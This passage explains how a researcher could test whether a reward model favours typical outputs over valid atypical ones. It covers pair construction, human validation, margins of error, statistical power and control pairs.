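A researcher could test for prototype bias in the same way:

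1. Write down the rule for a valid output before looking at any outputs.
2. Collect 200 prompts with a typical and an atypical output for each, similar in length and polish. Measure typicality by frequency or by likelihood under a base model. Verbalized sampling is one way to find unusual candidates.
3. Show three people the rule and have them judge each output separately, without telling them which is typical. Replace any pair in which they don't accept both outputs.
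4. Score both outputs with the reward model and count how often the typical one wins.

The judges need to see the rule. Otherwise, they might assume that an output is valid because it is typical. Some will still read the rule narrowly and reject unusual outputs that are valid. The researcher then replaces the pairs containing those outputs, so the test may leave out the most unusual ones.

If the model has no preference, the typical output should win about 100 of the 200 pairs. The 95% margin of error is:

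1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.069

This is about 7 percentage points, so 114 or more wins for the typical output would be evidence of prototype bias. If the typical output's true win rate were 60%, the test would detect the bias about four times in five. At 55%, it would detect it only about three times in ten, so a researcher looking for a bias that small should use more pairs. Even a small bias can matter when a developer selects the best of many outputs.

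A reward model that scored outputs at random would also come out near 50%, so the researcher needs a second set of pairs in which the typical output breaks the rule and the atypical one follows it. A good reward model should choose the valid output in nearly all of these pairs.

Asking another group of people which output in each pair they prefer would help show whether the model has learned their taste. Even if it has, 50% is still the right standard for a reward meant to measure only whether an output follows the instruction.

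The researcher can use the same pairs to test whether stating the rule removes the bias. Suppose the typical output wins 130 times when the reward model sees only the prompt, and 108 times when it also sees the rule. The researcher should look at the pairs whose winner changed. If 30 switched to the atypical output and 8 switched to the typical one, the rule almost certainly made a difference, because chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 tries. The typical output now wins 54% of the time, which is compatible with no remaining bias, but also with a true rate as high as 61%.
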